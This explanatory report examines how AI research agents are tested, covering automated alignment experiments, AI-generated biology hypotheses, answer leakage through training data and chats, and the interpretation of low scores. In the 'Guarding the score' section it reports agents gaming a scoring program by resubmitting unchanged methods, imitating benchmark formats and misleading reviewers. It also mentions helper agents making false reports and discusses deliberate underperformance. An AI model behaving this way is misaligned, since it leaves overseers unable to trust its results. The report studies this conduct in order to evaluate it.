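Claude Opus 4.8, which failed both shadow evaluations, did much better when a program scored each idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small, freely downloadable models: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, power seeking, privacy violations, concealed uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), obeying instructions hidden in data, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

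For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate program and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. On each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which penalises methods with uneven gains. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero.

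Anthropic, where the study originated, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on another open problem with a measurable result, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

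Most of the methods in the August study were refinements of known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can improve an existing technique by trial and error, but weak evidence that they can invent a new one.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

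The comparison is unequal because the researchers never saw a score. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who had seen such a result could have adjusted the method and tried again, as the agents did about 150 times. The agents' best score is also partly luck, because it is the highest of so many. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

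Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, make the gap look larger than it is. The 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, whereas the 20% is an average over six human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller difference.

Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" and more as support for a workflow in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent used about $4 of model calls an hour and a researcher received $150. Chen and colleagues later made the limitation clearer by changing how the abstract of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the human proposals, from "methods" to "one-shot methods".

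### Guarding the score

A score helps because an agent can use it to find out within about an hour whether an idea worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations received only written reviews, which identified faults but left the agents to work out what to try next. But an agent can raise a score without improving the behaviour the score is supposed to measure, just as a search can exploit a loose verifier in mathematics.

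Chen and colleagues hid the test examples, kept one benchmark secret and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden data before each run, and each agent had to describe its method before it saw the result. Finally, the team used Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Models trained with the selected methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

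A monitor still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

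The shadow evaluations had no automatic score to inflate, and experts gave the final verdict. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents reported something false five times, but the main agent caught it each time. However, both main agents gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

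It also matters who measures the result. Several of Lee and colleagues' projects had a numerical target, and no agent passed those either. The agents measured and wrote up their own results, whereas in Chen and colleagues' study a separate program did the scoring.

Many research questions have no trustworthy score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in such areas, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The two papers in the shadow evaluations were poor enough for their reviewers to reject with confidence, but a better paper with one hidden flaw would be much harder to grade correctly.

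## Biology and physics: unpublished findings as the hidden answer

Biologists usually have to run experiments to find out whether a hypothesis is right. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that validating an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades. They avoided the wait by asking Google's AI co-scientist a question that a laboratory had already answered but not yet published. The co-scientist is a harness that uses language models to propose and rank hypotheses.

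### How a virus-like element finds a tail

The question concerned relatives of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage typically has a protein shell containing its DNA and a tail through which it injects the DNA into a bacterium. Some bacterial chromosomes contain pieces of DNA that have the genes for such a shell but not for a tail. Biologists had found these pieces in several species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage tail can usually attach only to certain bacteria.

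The groups of José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa at Imperial College London had found the explanation. The elements can pick up tails floating outside cells, so a shell can join a tail from a phage that infects a different species. The tail then gets the shell into a new host.

The co-scientist returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the laboratory's finding. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Costa told the BBC "the main hypothesis was a mirror of the experimental results", which had taken the researchers several years to reach. According to Penadés, the other four also made sense. His group began working on one that it had never thought of.

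### How much was left to find

Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements take tails from phages, and the co-scientist received it as background. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from outside the cell, and so from phages of other species.

This step may have been easier for a system than for the researchers, who had at first thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The co-scientist may have found the answer because it overlooked this apparent restriction, in which case it was partly lucky, or because it saw that the evidence for the restriction was weak. We can't tell which from the ranking alone.

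Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credits the system with putting the bits together. Combining published findings is a useful skill, and the systems did something similar with Schwartz's published proof in First Proof's second batch. But it is weaker evidence of an original idea than the researchers' surprise suggests. A better test of the difficulty would be to give phage biologists from other laboratories the same question and papers, and count how many put the same hypothesis first.

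The comparison with several years of work is also misleading, because the researchers had to find the explanation and show experimentally that it was true, whereas the co-scientist only had to propose it. Without the laboratory's results, nobody would have known that the first hypothesis on the list deserved more attention than the fifth.

### Right by luck

A system that guessed the right range of p for the weighted coins without proving it would have failed First Proof. In the co-scientist test, the hypothesis was the whole answer, so luck could affect the result much more.

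If a system ranks a question's five plausible explanations at random, it puts the right one first 20% of the time, so success on a single question is weak evidence of skill. On ten such questions, the system would have only about a 3% chance of putting the right explanation first at least five times.

Examiners should decide in advance whether only the top hypothesis counts as a success. If there are ten plausible explanations, a random choice is right 10% of the time, but a random list of five contains the right one half the time. Examiners should also decide how specific the hypothesis must be, because "the elements use tails from other phages" leaves out where the shell and the tail meet.

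The people who had the answer also helped to judge the match, and Penadés and Costa wrote the paper with Google researchers. The match was close, so this doesn't cast doubt on it. But for a vaguer hypothesis, an outside expert comparing it with a sealed description of the finding would be a more reliable judge.

Google also tested the co-scientist without a hidden answer. The system proposed new drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and experiments on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory supported them. No answer could leak, as with an unsolved problem in mathematics, but this kind of test requires new laboratory work on every suggestion, including the ones that fail.

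### An enzyme system in giant viruses

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, Anthropic announced a finding from its new biology laboratory and said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a biologist replied that he had been studying the same system for four years and had discussed it with Claude.

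Anthropic's scientists asked for new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In the prompt, they suggested looking for undescribed partner genes beside the enzyme's gene, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report on the company's preprint. Almost 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins for 21 hours. They narrowed the candidates to about 3,500 and then to 20.

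The discovery came from a feature that the prompt did not mention. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed a short motif that repeated at regular intervals. It called the stretch "spectacular", measured the spacing, compared the pattern with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists.

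The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the cell copies an array of repeats into short RNAs, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. The new system, ART, has an enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, from which the cell also makes short RNAs. In older measurements on a phage that infects staphylococci, these RNAs made up up to 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection.

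ART has none of the genes for CRISPR's proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

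Parts of the system had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described such an enzyme in a giant phage, and a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic identified the repeats and their link to the partner gene, and proposed that all three belong to one family of systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

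### What Mestre shared with Claude

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried the New York Times report on his claim. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of that report, gives the dates.

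| Point | Mestre | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First sight of the enzymes as a system worth studying | 2022 | 2026 |
| RNAs linked to the enzymes | his group identified them more than a year before the announcement | identified in 2026 |
| Data from a 2022 experiment | his group had analysed them | Claude found them by itself |
| Mestre's unpublished work | he put dissertation and manuscript drafts, analyses and descriptions of the systems into his private Claude account | Claude did not train on users' conversations, and the biology team cannot access them |
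| Human direction | probably more than "autonomous discovery" suggests | "only high-level direction" |

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove that it did. He told CNN he saw two possible explanations. Either information about his research had somehow reached the model in training, or people had brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement implied. He found the second more plausible.

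Anthropic also replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. This doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Mestre's group could have found the system first without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

The company's best evidence that Claude did not simply recall the answer is in its preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show the model recognising the repeats while it read the DNA. They also trace this recognition to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. So the model could have found the pattern without any memory of Mestre's drafts. But this doesn't prove that it had never seen them, and seeing them might have made it more likely to look in the right place. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of the search and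 its statement about the training data.

Mestre's second explanation is easier to assess, because some of the direction the agents received is public. People chose the enzyme family and told the agents to look at neighbouring genes, and biologists already knew that such enzymes in bacteria often work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded beside them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Its lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The prompt therefore led the agents to a promising region, and only the next step, in which they noticed something there that the prompt had not described, can fairly be called autonomous.

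Mestre's dissertation would have made an excellent answer key if he had never put it into Claude. It described the system before the search began, and Mestre had no part in the search. Two independent discoveries would also have been good evidence that the pattern is worth studying, but nobody outside Anthropic can now be sure that they were independent. Mestre has said that he is ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to share unpublished results with such tools. Chat logs could leak the answers in any test that relies on withholding them, but here the scientist may also lose credit for years of work.

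### Physics problems with answers a program can grade

Some research questions in physics can be answered by calculation from stated assumptions, without a laboratory. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced a benchmark of such questions. Physicists wrote unpublished, self-contained challenges like those a mentor might give a junior researcher, and a program grades the answers.

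The test works only if the final answer is hard to guess. A coin flip will correctly answer whether a material conducts electricity half the time, but a guess has almost no chance of matching a formula for its conductivity at any temperature. A program can still grade the formula, even though the same formula can be written in several ways. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are always equal, which a computer can check by algebra or by trying several values of x.

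A correct formula, like a correct final answer in mathematics, may still rest on faulty reasoning, but it is much better evidence than a correct choice among five hypotheses.

CritPt also breaks its challenges into checkpoints, smaller tasks that show which parts of a problem a model can handle. Long calculations need them because errors accumulate. If a model gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. The final score alone would greatly understate its ability at the individual steps, although a physicist who needs the final answer would still get a wrong one about two times in three.

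In September 2025, the benchmark's creators found a "striking gap" between what the models they tested could do and the depth, rigour and creativity that physics research requires. Those models are more than a year old, so the finding is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do. Lee and colleagues' projects from October 2026, which included plasma physics, are more recent evidence, but they required a whole research paper, not just a correct result.

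### When the answer comes from an experiment

CritPt's answers are closer to mathematics than to Penadés's finding, because a physicist can check them by redoing the calculation. Checking an experimental result in biology may require repeating the experiment, and even a careful laboratory can have the wrong explanation.

If Penadés's group had run the test while it still believed that tails came only from phages in the same cell, its answer key would have been too narrow, and a system that correctly proposed tails from outside would have failed. A correct proof in mathematics can also surprise the examiners, but referees can check it right away, as they did with ProofCouncil's unexpected use of Girsanov's theorem.

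The hypothesis that was new to Penadés's group also gets no credit in a comparison with the hidden answer. It could turn out to be the most valuable of the five, because the laboratory already had the first one, but the group can only find out by doing more experiments.

Examiners could get a larger sample by asking systems to predict the results of many completed but unpublished experiments. In the simplest version, the system predicts only whether a treatment raises or lowers a measured quantity. A system guessing at random would get at least 6 out of 10 predictions right 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time.

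Experiments tend to come out the way researchers expect, and the examiners would also have to account for this. If the treatment raises the quantity in 70 of the 100 experiments, a system that always answers "raises" scores 70% without understanding any of them. Scientists from the same field, given the same descriptions, would be a better baseline than a coin flip.

Even a good predictor would save only part of the work. Anthropic's agents took 21 hours to find ART, and the company's scientists still have to discover what ART does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

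## How answers reach a model, and how tests keep them out

Mestre put his dissertation drafts into a chatbot, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that its enzyme search didn't use them. An answer can also reach a model through its training data, a web search during the run, a published theorem close to the one it has to prove, or the wording of the question. A control that blocks one route usually leaves the others open. For example, First Proof encrypted its answers in February, but the main idea of problem 10 had been online in a preprint since 2016.

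### Training data

Using problems with unpublished answers is the best way to keep the answers out of a model's training data, but such problems are scarce. Organisers who need hundreds of problems usually take them from new papers, which supply both the questions and the answers. They then check that the results appeared after the model's training cut-off, the last date from which its developer collected web data. If a theorem first appeared online after that date, the model can't have learned it from the web.

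RealMath, a benchmark that Abouzaid and colleagues describe in their first paper, uses a program to collect results from mathematics and computer science papers posted after the cut-off of the models under test. Its designers plan to refresh the questions periodically. LemmaBench uses a single week's preprints, and MathArena's ArXivMath takes short-answer questions from recent papers. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theoretical computer science, with 398 theorems from 138 papers at two of the field's 2026 conferences.

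Publication dates and training cut-offs are less reliable than they look. A paper at a 2026 conference may have been online as a preprint months earlier, and its results may have appeared in talks before that. Yang and colleagues describe the models' cut-offs as "assumed", and they used GPT-5.5 to compare harnesses because its earlier cut-off left more theorems that were new to it. A cut-off for web data also doesn't cover users' chats, which a company may collect and train on later.

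Comparing dates also can't show whether a new paper contains an old result, which may be the case for some of MathArena's questions.

The scores on TCSAlgBench suggest that the models had not memorised most of its proofs. The model judges accepted a proof from even the best harness for only 25.4% of the theorems in five runs. But a few memorised proofs could still change the ranking of two systems with similar scores.

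### Web search during the run

A system with web access may find the source paper and copy its proof. The simplest control is to switch search off, but this also takes away an ordinary research tool. First Proof allowed search because its answers were not online and the conditions were meant to resemble real work.

Other tests restrict what a search can find. Yang and colleagues ran every system offline, with a fixed library of earlier work that the source papers cite. The library excludes the source papers, so systems can't copy from them, but it still gives a hint because the human authors have already picked out the relevant papers from a huge literature. Yang and colleagues accept this because they want to test the stage of research after someone has found the problem and the literature.

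In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search tool that returned only titles, abstracts and publication details. It checked the release date of each version of a preprint, not just the first, because the abstract of a later version may announce the result that the system has to prove. With this tool, their agent completed 20 of 51 proofs. However, all 51 results came from published papers, so the date check could not help if a model had already seen the proof in training.

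While working on the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents read from a stored copy of the internet. It excluded anything posted after it was made, but OpenAI didn't date the copy in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell what it could have contained.

Organisers can also read the logs afterwards to see which pages a system opened, as Feng and colleagues did with Aletheia, but the logs can't show whether the model learned a proof in training. This check also needs complete logs. First Proof required them for its second batch, but OpenAI's summaries of ten results did not include them.

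An agent with tools may also go looking for the answer or the grading program, so organisers should keep both out of its reach.

### A published theorem nearby

Withholding an answer doesn't help much if a published proof needs only translation, as Schwartz's did. Organisers usually control for this by searching the literature, and they need to do so both before and after the run.

Before the run, problem setters can search only for the terms in the question and in their own proof. Afterwards, they can search for the terms in the system's answer, which may come from a different field. Kolda found the 2016 preprint this way.

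The later search can change a result considerably. It cut the number of new results credited to Aletheia on the Erdős problems from nine to five.

No search can prove that a result is new, and experts may disagree about whether an earlier result is too similar. Organisers also shouldn't drop every problem that has a similar published result, because lemmas in real papers often have one, and a mathematician would be glad of a system that found it. In October, First Proof chose to keep such problems and grade attribution separately, so that a referee can credit a system for a correct adaptation and still penalise it for hiding where the idea came from.

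### What the question gives away

Wording a problem as "Prove that" instead of "Is it true that" reveals that the statement is true and that somebody probably has a proof. Knowing which direction to pursue can remove most of the work. In First Proof's second batch, the contributors of problem 7 would have saved most of their time if they had been told to find a counterexample.

If a neutrally worded question has a yes-or-no answer, a guess is right half the time, so the test has to require a proof. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions that ask for a proof and others the versions that ask for a disproof. No group had to choose a direction, but the company had to pay for work on both.

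In computer science, a theorem often names the method that proves it, for example by stating that "Algorithm 1" solves a problem within a certain time. Yang and colleagues rewrote such statements to say only that an algorithm with this running time exists, and they removed the paper's own lemmas. A system then has to invent the algorithm, but it still knows what running time to aim for, which the original researchers may have had to discover.

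People reviewed 61 of the 398 rewritten statements. Of those 61, 40 had not been used to develop the rewriting rules, and the reviewers judged all 40 to be complete and faithful to the source. This is good evidence that the problems are fair, but the reviewers were not asked whether any hints remained.

The rules of a test can also contain a hint. First Proof announced in February that every question had a proof of about five pages or less, so entrants knew that a short argument existed. Researchers rarely know this about a lemma they haven't yet proved.

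Even a rumour that a problem has been solved can prompt an attempt on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began its work on the Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of them, and went on to spend millions of dollars. The rumour contained no mathematics and was partly wrong, but it made a solution seem close enough to be worth the money.

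### Chats and drafts

With an ordinary chatbot account, the company stores what the user types, and a setting controls whether it may train on that text. First Proof's organisers relied on this setting in February and switched to zero data retention in April.

Zero data retention is safer than switching training off because the company keeps nothing that it could use if its policy changes. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI told members of a programme for security specialists that, from 29 November, it would train on their sessions from personal accounts, even if they had switched training off. The change did not affect sessions with zero data retention. After complaints, OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out. The change doesn't apply to other uses of ChatGPT, so it would not expose a mathematician's chats, but it is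 a reason not to treat the training setting as permanent.

Even zero data retention doesn't fully protect an answer. Companies don't offer it for every model, as First Proof found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Outsiders also have to trust that the company deletes the data. And it covers only the organisers' own sessions, so if a co-author pastes the proof into a personal account to improve the English, the answer may be stored there.

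### Allegations about private chats

In September 2026, this worry became a public dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the equations of fluid flow with several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On 6 September, OpenAI staff told him that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and he asked whether it had been trained on those drafts. By his account, they said the model did not look up users' data but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI announced the solution two days later. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used the drafts.

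OpenAI replied in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely.

De-identified data is information without the details that identify a person. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that the ideas in such data may survive, and that OpenAI has not made its exact process public. De-identification does little to protect a test with withheld answers, because removing the author's name from a proof leaves the proof intact.

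OpenAI soon made a stronger denial in a statement to the New York Times. According to La Nación's *¿La IA puede robarse tus ideas?* (2026), the company said it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, asked why the denial covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out an influence it had been unable to rule out a few days earlier.

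Those two months matter most, because the pair made their main progress in mid-August. But they had been working on the project for much longer, and the denial doesn't cover their earlier drafts. OpenAI also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. For fluids without viscosity, OpenAI proved that the flow can break down by itself, while Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that it can break down under an outside force. This difference is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against a more general influence, since a model could learn from a draft which approach is promising and then prove a different theorem.

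Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, has raised a similar question about one of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. The result is the first known example of a non-sofic group, roughly a system of symmetries that finite ones cannot approximate. Thom had discussed related research in private ChatGPT sessions and asked OpenAI's researchers whether these had contributed to the result. One replied that "that did not happen". Thom objects that this left open whether OpenAI had trained on his sessions, and Notebookcheck reports that he considers the answer misleading. OpenAI had not publicly answered his posts at the time of these reports.

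Buckmaster has also suggested a less direct route, through research proposals. Review panels have to summarise these, and he told CNBC that reviewers may use language models to do so, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. A proposal describes what its author hopes to prove and how, so it could reveal almost as much as a draft. But this is a suspicion, and NDTV gives no example of a proposal that influenced a result.

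None of these cases shows that a chat or proposal led to a proof, but outsiders can't rule it out. An independent auditor with access to the training data could at least search it for passages from the drafts. Until someone does this, organisers should assume that any stored chat about an answer might have leaked, and ask contributors to declare such chats before the test. Buckmaster still uses AI tools but no longer enters ideas he considers original.

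### Sealing an answer

Organisers also need to prove that they had an answer before the test and did not alter it after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment lets them do this without showing the answer to anyone. It relies on a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

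1. The author writes the answer in a file and adds a long random string.
2. The author calculates the hash of the whole file and publishes it before the test, in a place where others can confirm the date.
3. The systems do the test. The file and the random string stay private.
4. Afterwards, the author publishes both.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches the published one, the answer existed on that date and nobody has changed it.

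The random string stops an entrant from checking guesses against the hash. If the answer were "yes" or "no" and there were no string, an entrant could hash both words and see which one matches. With a random string of 128 bits, the entrant would have to try up to about 3 × 10³⁸ strings for each word.

A commitment doesn't prove that the answer is correct. A dishonest organiser could also publish one hash for "yes" and another for "no", then reveal only the convenient one. The announcement should therefore state which question each hash belongs to and list only one hash per question.

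First Proof used encryption, which scrambles a file so that a key can restore it. Anyone who got the key early could have read the proofs, a risk that hashes avoid because no key turns a hash back into a file. But everyone already has the encrypted file, so the organisers can't lose the answer and need to release only the key. Encryption is mainly meant to keep files secret, but with a standard cipher nobody could realistically find a second key that turns the same file into a different readable proof, so First Proof's encryption also let readers check that the proofs hadn't been changed.

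Neither method stops a leak from the author. If a contributor explains the proof in a seminar that someone records, or asks a chatbot to check it, the hash will still match and the key will still work. Researchers can also protect their claim to an idea by publishing a hash of a draft before they show it to a chatbot. The hash would prove what the draft contained at that time, but not whether a model learned from it.

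### When the developer holds the problems

A developer may also hold some of a test's problems and solutions because it paid for them, as OpenAI does with Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed the funding late, and in January 2025 some people in the AI community accused it of acting improperly.

OpenAI's access to the problems does not show that it trained on them, but doing so would be easy because each answer is a number or a formula that a program can check. A developer can let a model attempt such a problem many times and reinforce whatever led to the right answer. Abouzaid and colleagues mention this as a feature of the format. A developer could also gain an advantage without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose which version of a model to release.

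OpenAI holds only some of the problems, so Epoch AI can compare a model's score on those with its score on the rest. The comparison needs many problems, and the two groups must be equally hard. With 50 problems in each group and scores around 50%, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance. The comparison would therefore catch a developer that had trained heavily on the answers but could miss a smaller advantage.

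Epoch AI has been more open about its later list of unsolved problems and has named OpenAI as a buyer of the verifiers. Epoch has no solutions to share in advance, so access to this list does less harm than access to an answer key.

### A published batch is spent

First Proof's organisers publish each batch so that everyone can examine it, and they accept that they can't use it again. The published papers contain the proofs and also describe where the systems went wrong, so a model trained on them could learn which mistakes to avoid.

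The UCLA team has since run its newer harness, Ansatz, on both of the first two batches. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, it reports nine complete solutions in each, by the verdict of an AI verifier. It also counts a partial answer to the weighted coin problem as a pass, which gives Ansatz ten out of ten on the second batch. The same paper gives totals for three other systems:

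| System | When it ran | Passes in the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | before the proofs came out | 5 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | before | 5 |
| ProofCouncil | before | 6 |
| A plain model | after | 4 |
| Codex | after | 6 |
| Danus, another research harness | after | 7 |
| Ansatz | after | 10, one of them partial |

In June, no system had solved the problems on maps between boxes, matroids and von Neumann algebras. Ansatz passed on all three. The published proofs may have helped, but other differences could also explain the result. Ansatz is a different harness, some of its searches continued beyond the first attempt, and expert referees did not grade the answers. The plain model passed on only four problems, so clearly not every system got the answers from the published proofs.

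Ansatz also has a memory that can carry accepted claims, dead ends and advice from one project to the next. This is useful for research, but a rerun could draw on the harness's earlier attempts. The team can switch the memory off, and would have to do so before a fair rerun.

A rerun can still be clean if the model's training ended before the proofs came out and the system works offline. For example, anyone could use the June problems to compare two offline harnesses built on a model from May. Old batches are also useful for testing model judges, since expert verdicts on many of the answers are available. But a judge trained on the referees' published comments might reproduce a verdict without checking the proof.

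## How to read a low or mixed score

A leaked answer can make a score too high, but many more things can make it too low. In First Proof's June results, at least one failure had nothing to do with mathematics, and ten problems are too few to measure a system's ability precisely. The results therefore support a much weaker conclusion than "the humans are still winning", which Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers* drew from them.

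### Causes of failure

A solve rate counts every failure alike, whatever its cause:

| Cause | How to check for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Try again with more money, other prompts and other harnesses | GPT-6 Astra failed all 172 completed attempts on 56 of Epoch AI's Erdős conjectures |
| Too small a budget | Raise the limit and continue | Astra disproved Erdős problem 1 for $405, but the limit was $300 |
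| Weak prompt or harness | Run the same model in a different one | MerLean solved four problems in October, and one of its base models solved seven alone |
| Broken run | Read the logs and run it again | Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6 in June |
| Badly stated problem | Ask an expert which question the answer settles | Aletheia gave 50 correct answers that missed what Erdős meant |
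| Abstention or deliberate underperformance | Ask for an answer anyway, and compare with similar tasks | Siege returned nothing on five problems in October |
| Pre-screening | Publish the results for dropped candidates too | The models in First Proof's April trials had solved none of the ten June problems |
| Strict grader | Have somebody else grade the same answers | A single unmet condition failed a whole paper in Lee and colleagues' test |

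Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause of a low score to detect, because a model that holds back may look exactly like one that can't do the task. The tests of research mathematics include no clear case of it. The closest example is in machine learning, where Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, but the company chose this, not the model.

Several causes can also act together. In September, the UCLA team ran its Ansatz harness on June's problem about maps between boxes for almost six hours without success. The team then lifted the time limit and made Ansatz consult a model about its approach, and after about two more hours an AI verifier accepted a proof. The account in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* can't show whether the time or the advice made the difference. On the weighted coin problem,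 Ansatz continued for another 27 hours and still had only a partial answer.

Failing with a large budget doesn't prove that a system can't solve a problem either. Ansatz used about 83 million tokens on October's geodesic boundaries problem, more than on any other problem in that batch, and found no proof. Its main model there was GPT-6 Astra, which had solved the problem by itself in First Proof's test. Web search may explain part of the difference, since Astra had it in that test and Ansatz did not. But ProofCouncil used Astra with web search and also failed.

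A harness can matter even more outside mathematics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test in unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its earlier reasoning available. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do.

The choice of grader matters most near the pass mark. In June, one of three referees recommended major revisions, which would have meant a fail, for UCLA's answer to problem 7, but the editors passed it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* built a test for AI graders from the June answers, using only those on which the referees agreed. This gives a cleaner standard but leaves out the doubtful cases.

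A stricter grader also rejects more correct work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) examines this trade-off on 94 First Proof solutions, 59 of them invalid. A model judges each solution 15 times, and the experimenters vary how many of the 15 votes it takes to reject a solution. Requiring fewer votes can catch more of the invalid solutions but may also reject more of the 35 valid ones. Many model judges are too lenient to begin with. *QEDBench* (2026) found that they marked university-level proofs more generously than human experts did.

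### What ten problems can show

Suppose that a system would solve a certain share of a very large collection of similar problems, and that we see it try ten of them at random. The Wilson interval gives a range of solve rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the system solves a share s of n problems, the 95% interval is

(s + z²/2n ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

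The simpler textbook formula works badly for small sets of problems. For a score of nine out of ten, it puts the upper end of the range at 109%.

| Result | 95% interval for the solve rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June: 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| ProofCouncil in June: 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6 Astra in October: 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
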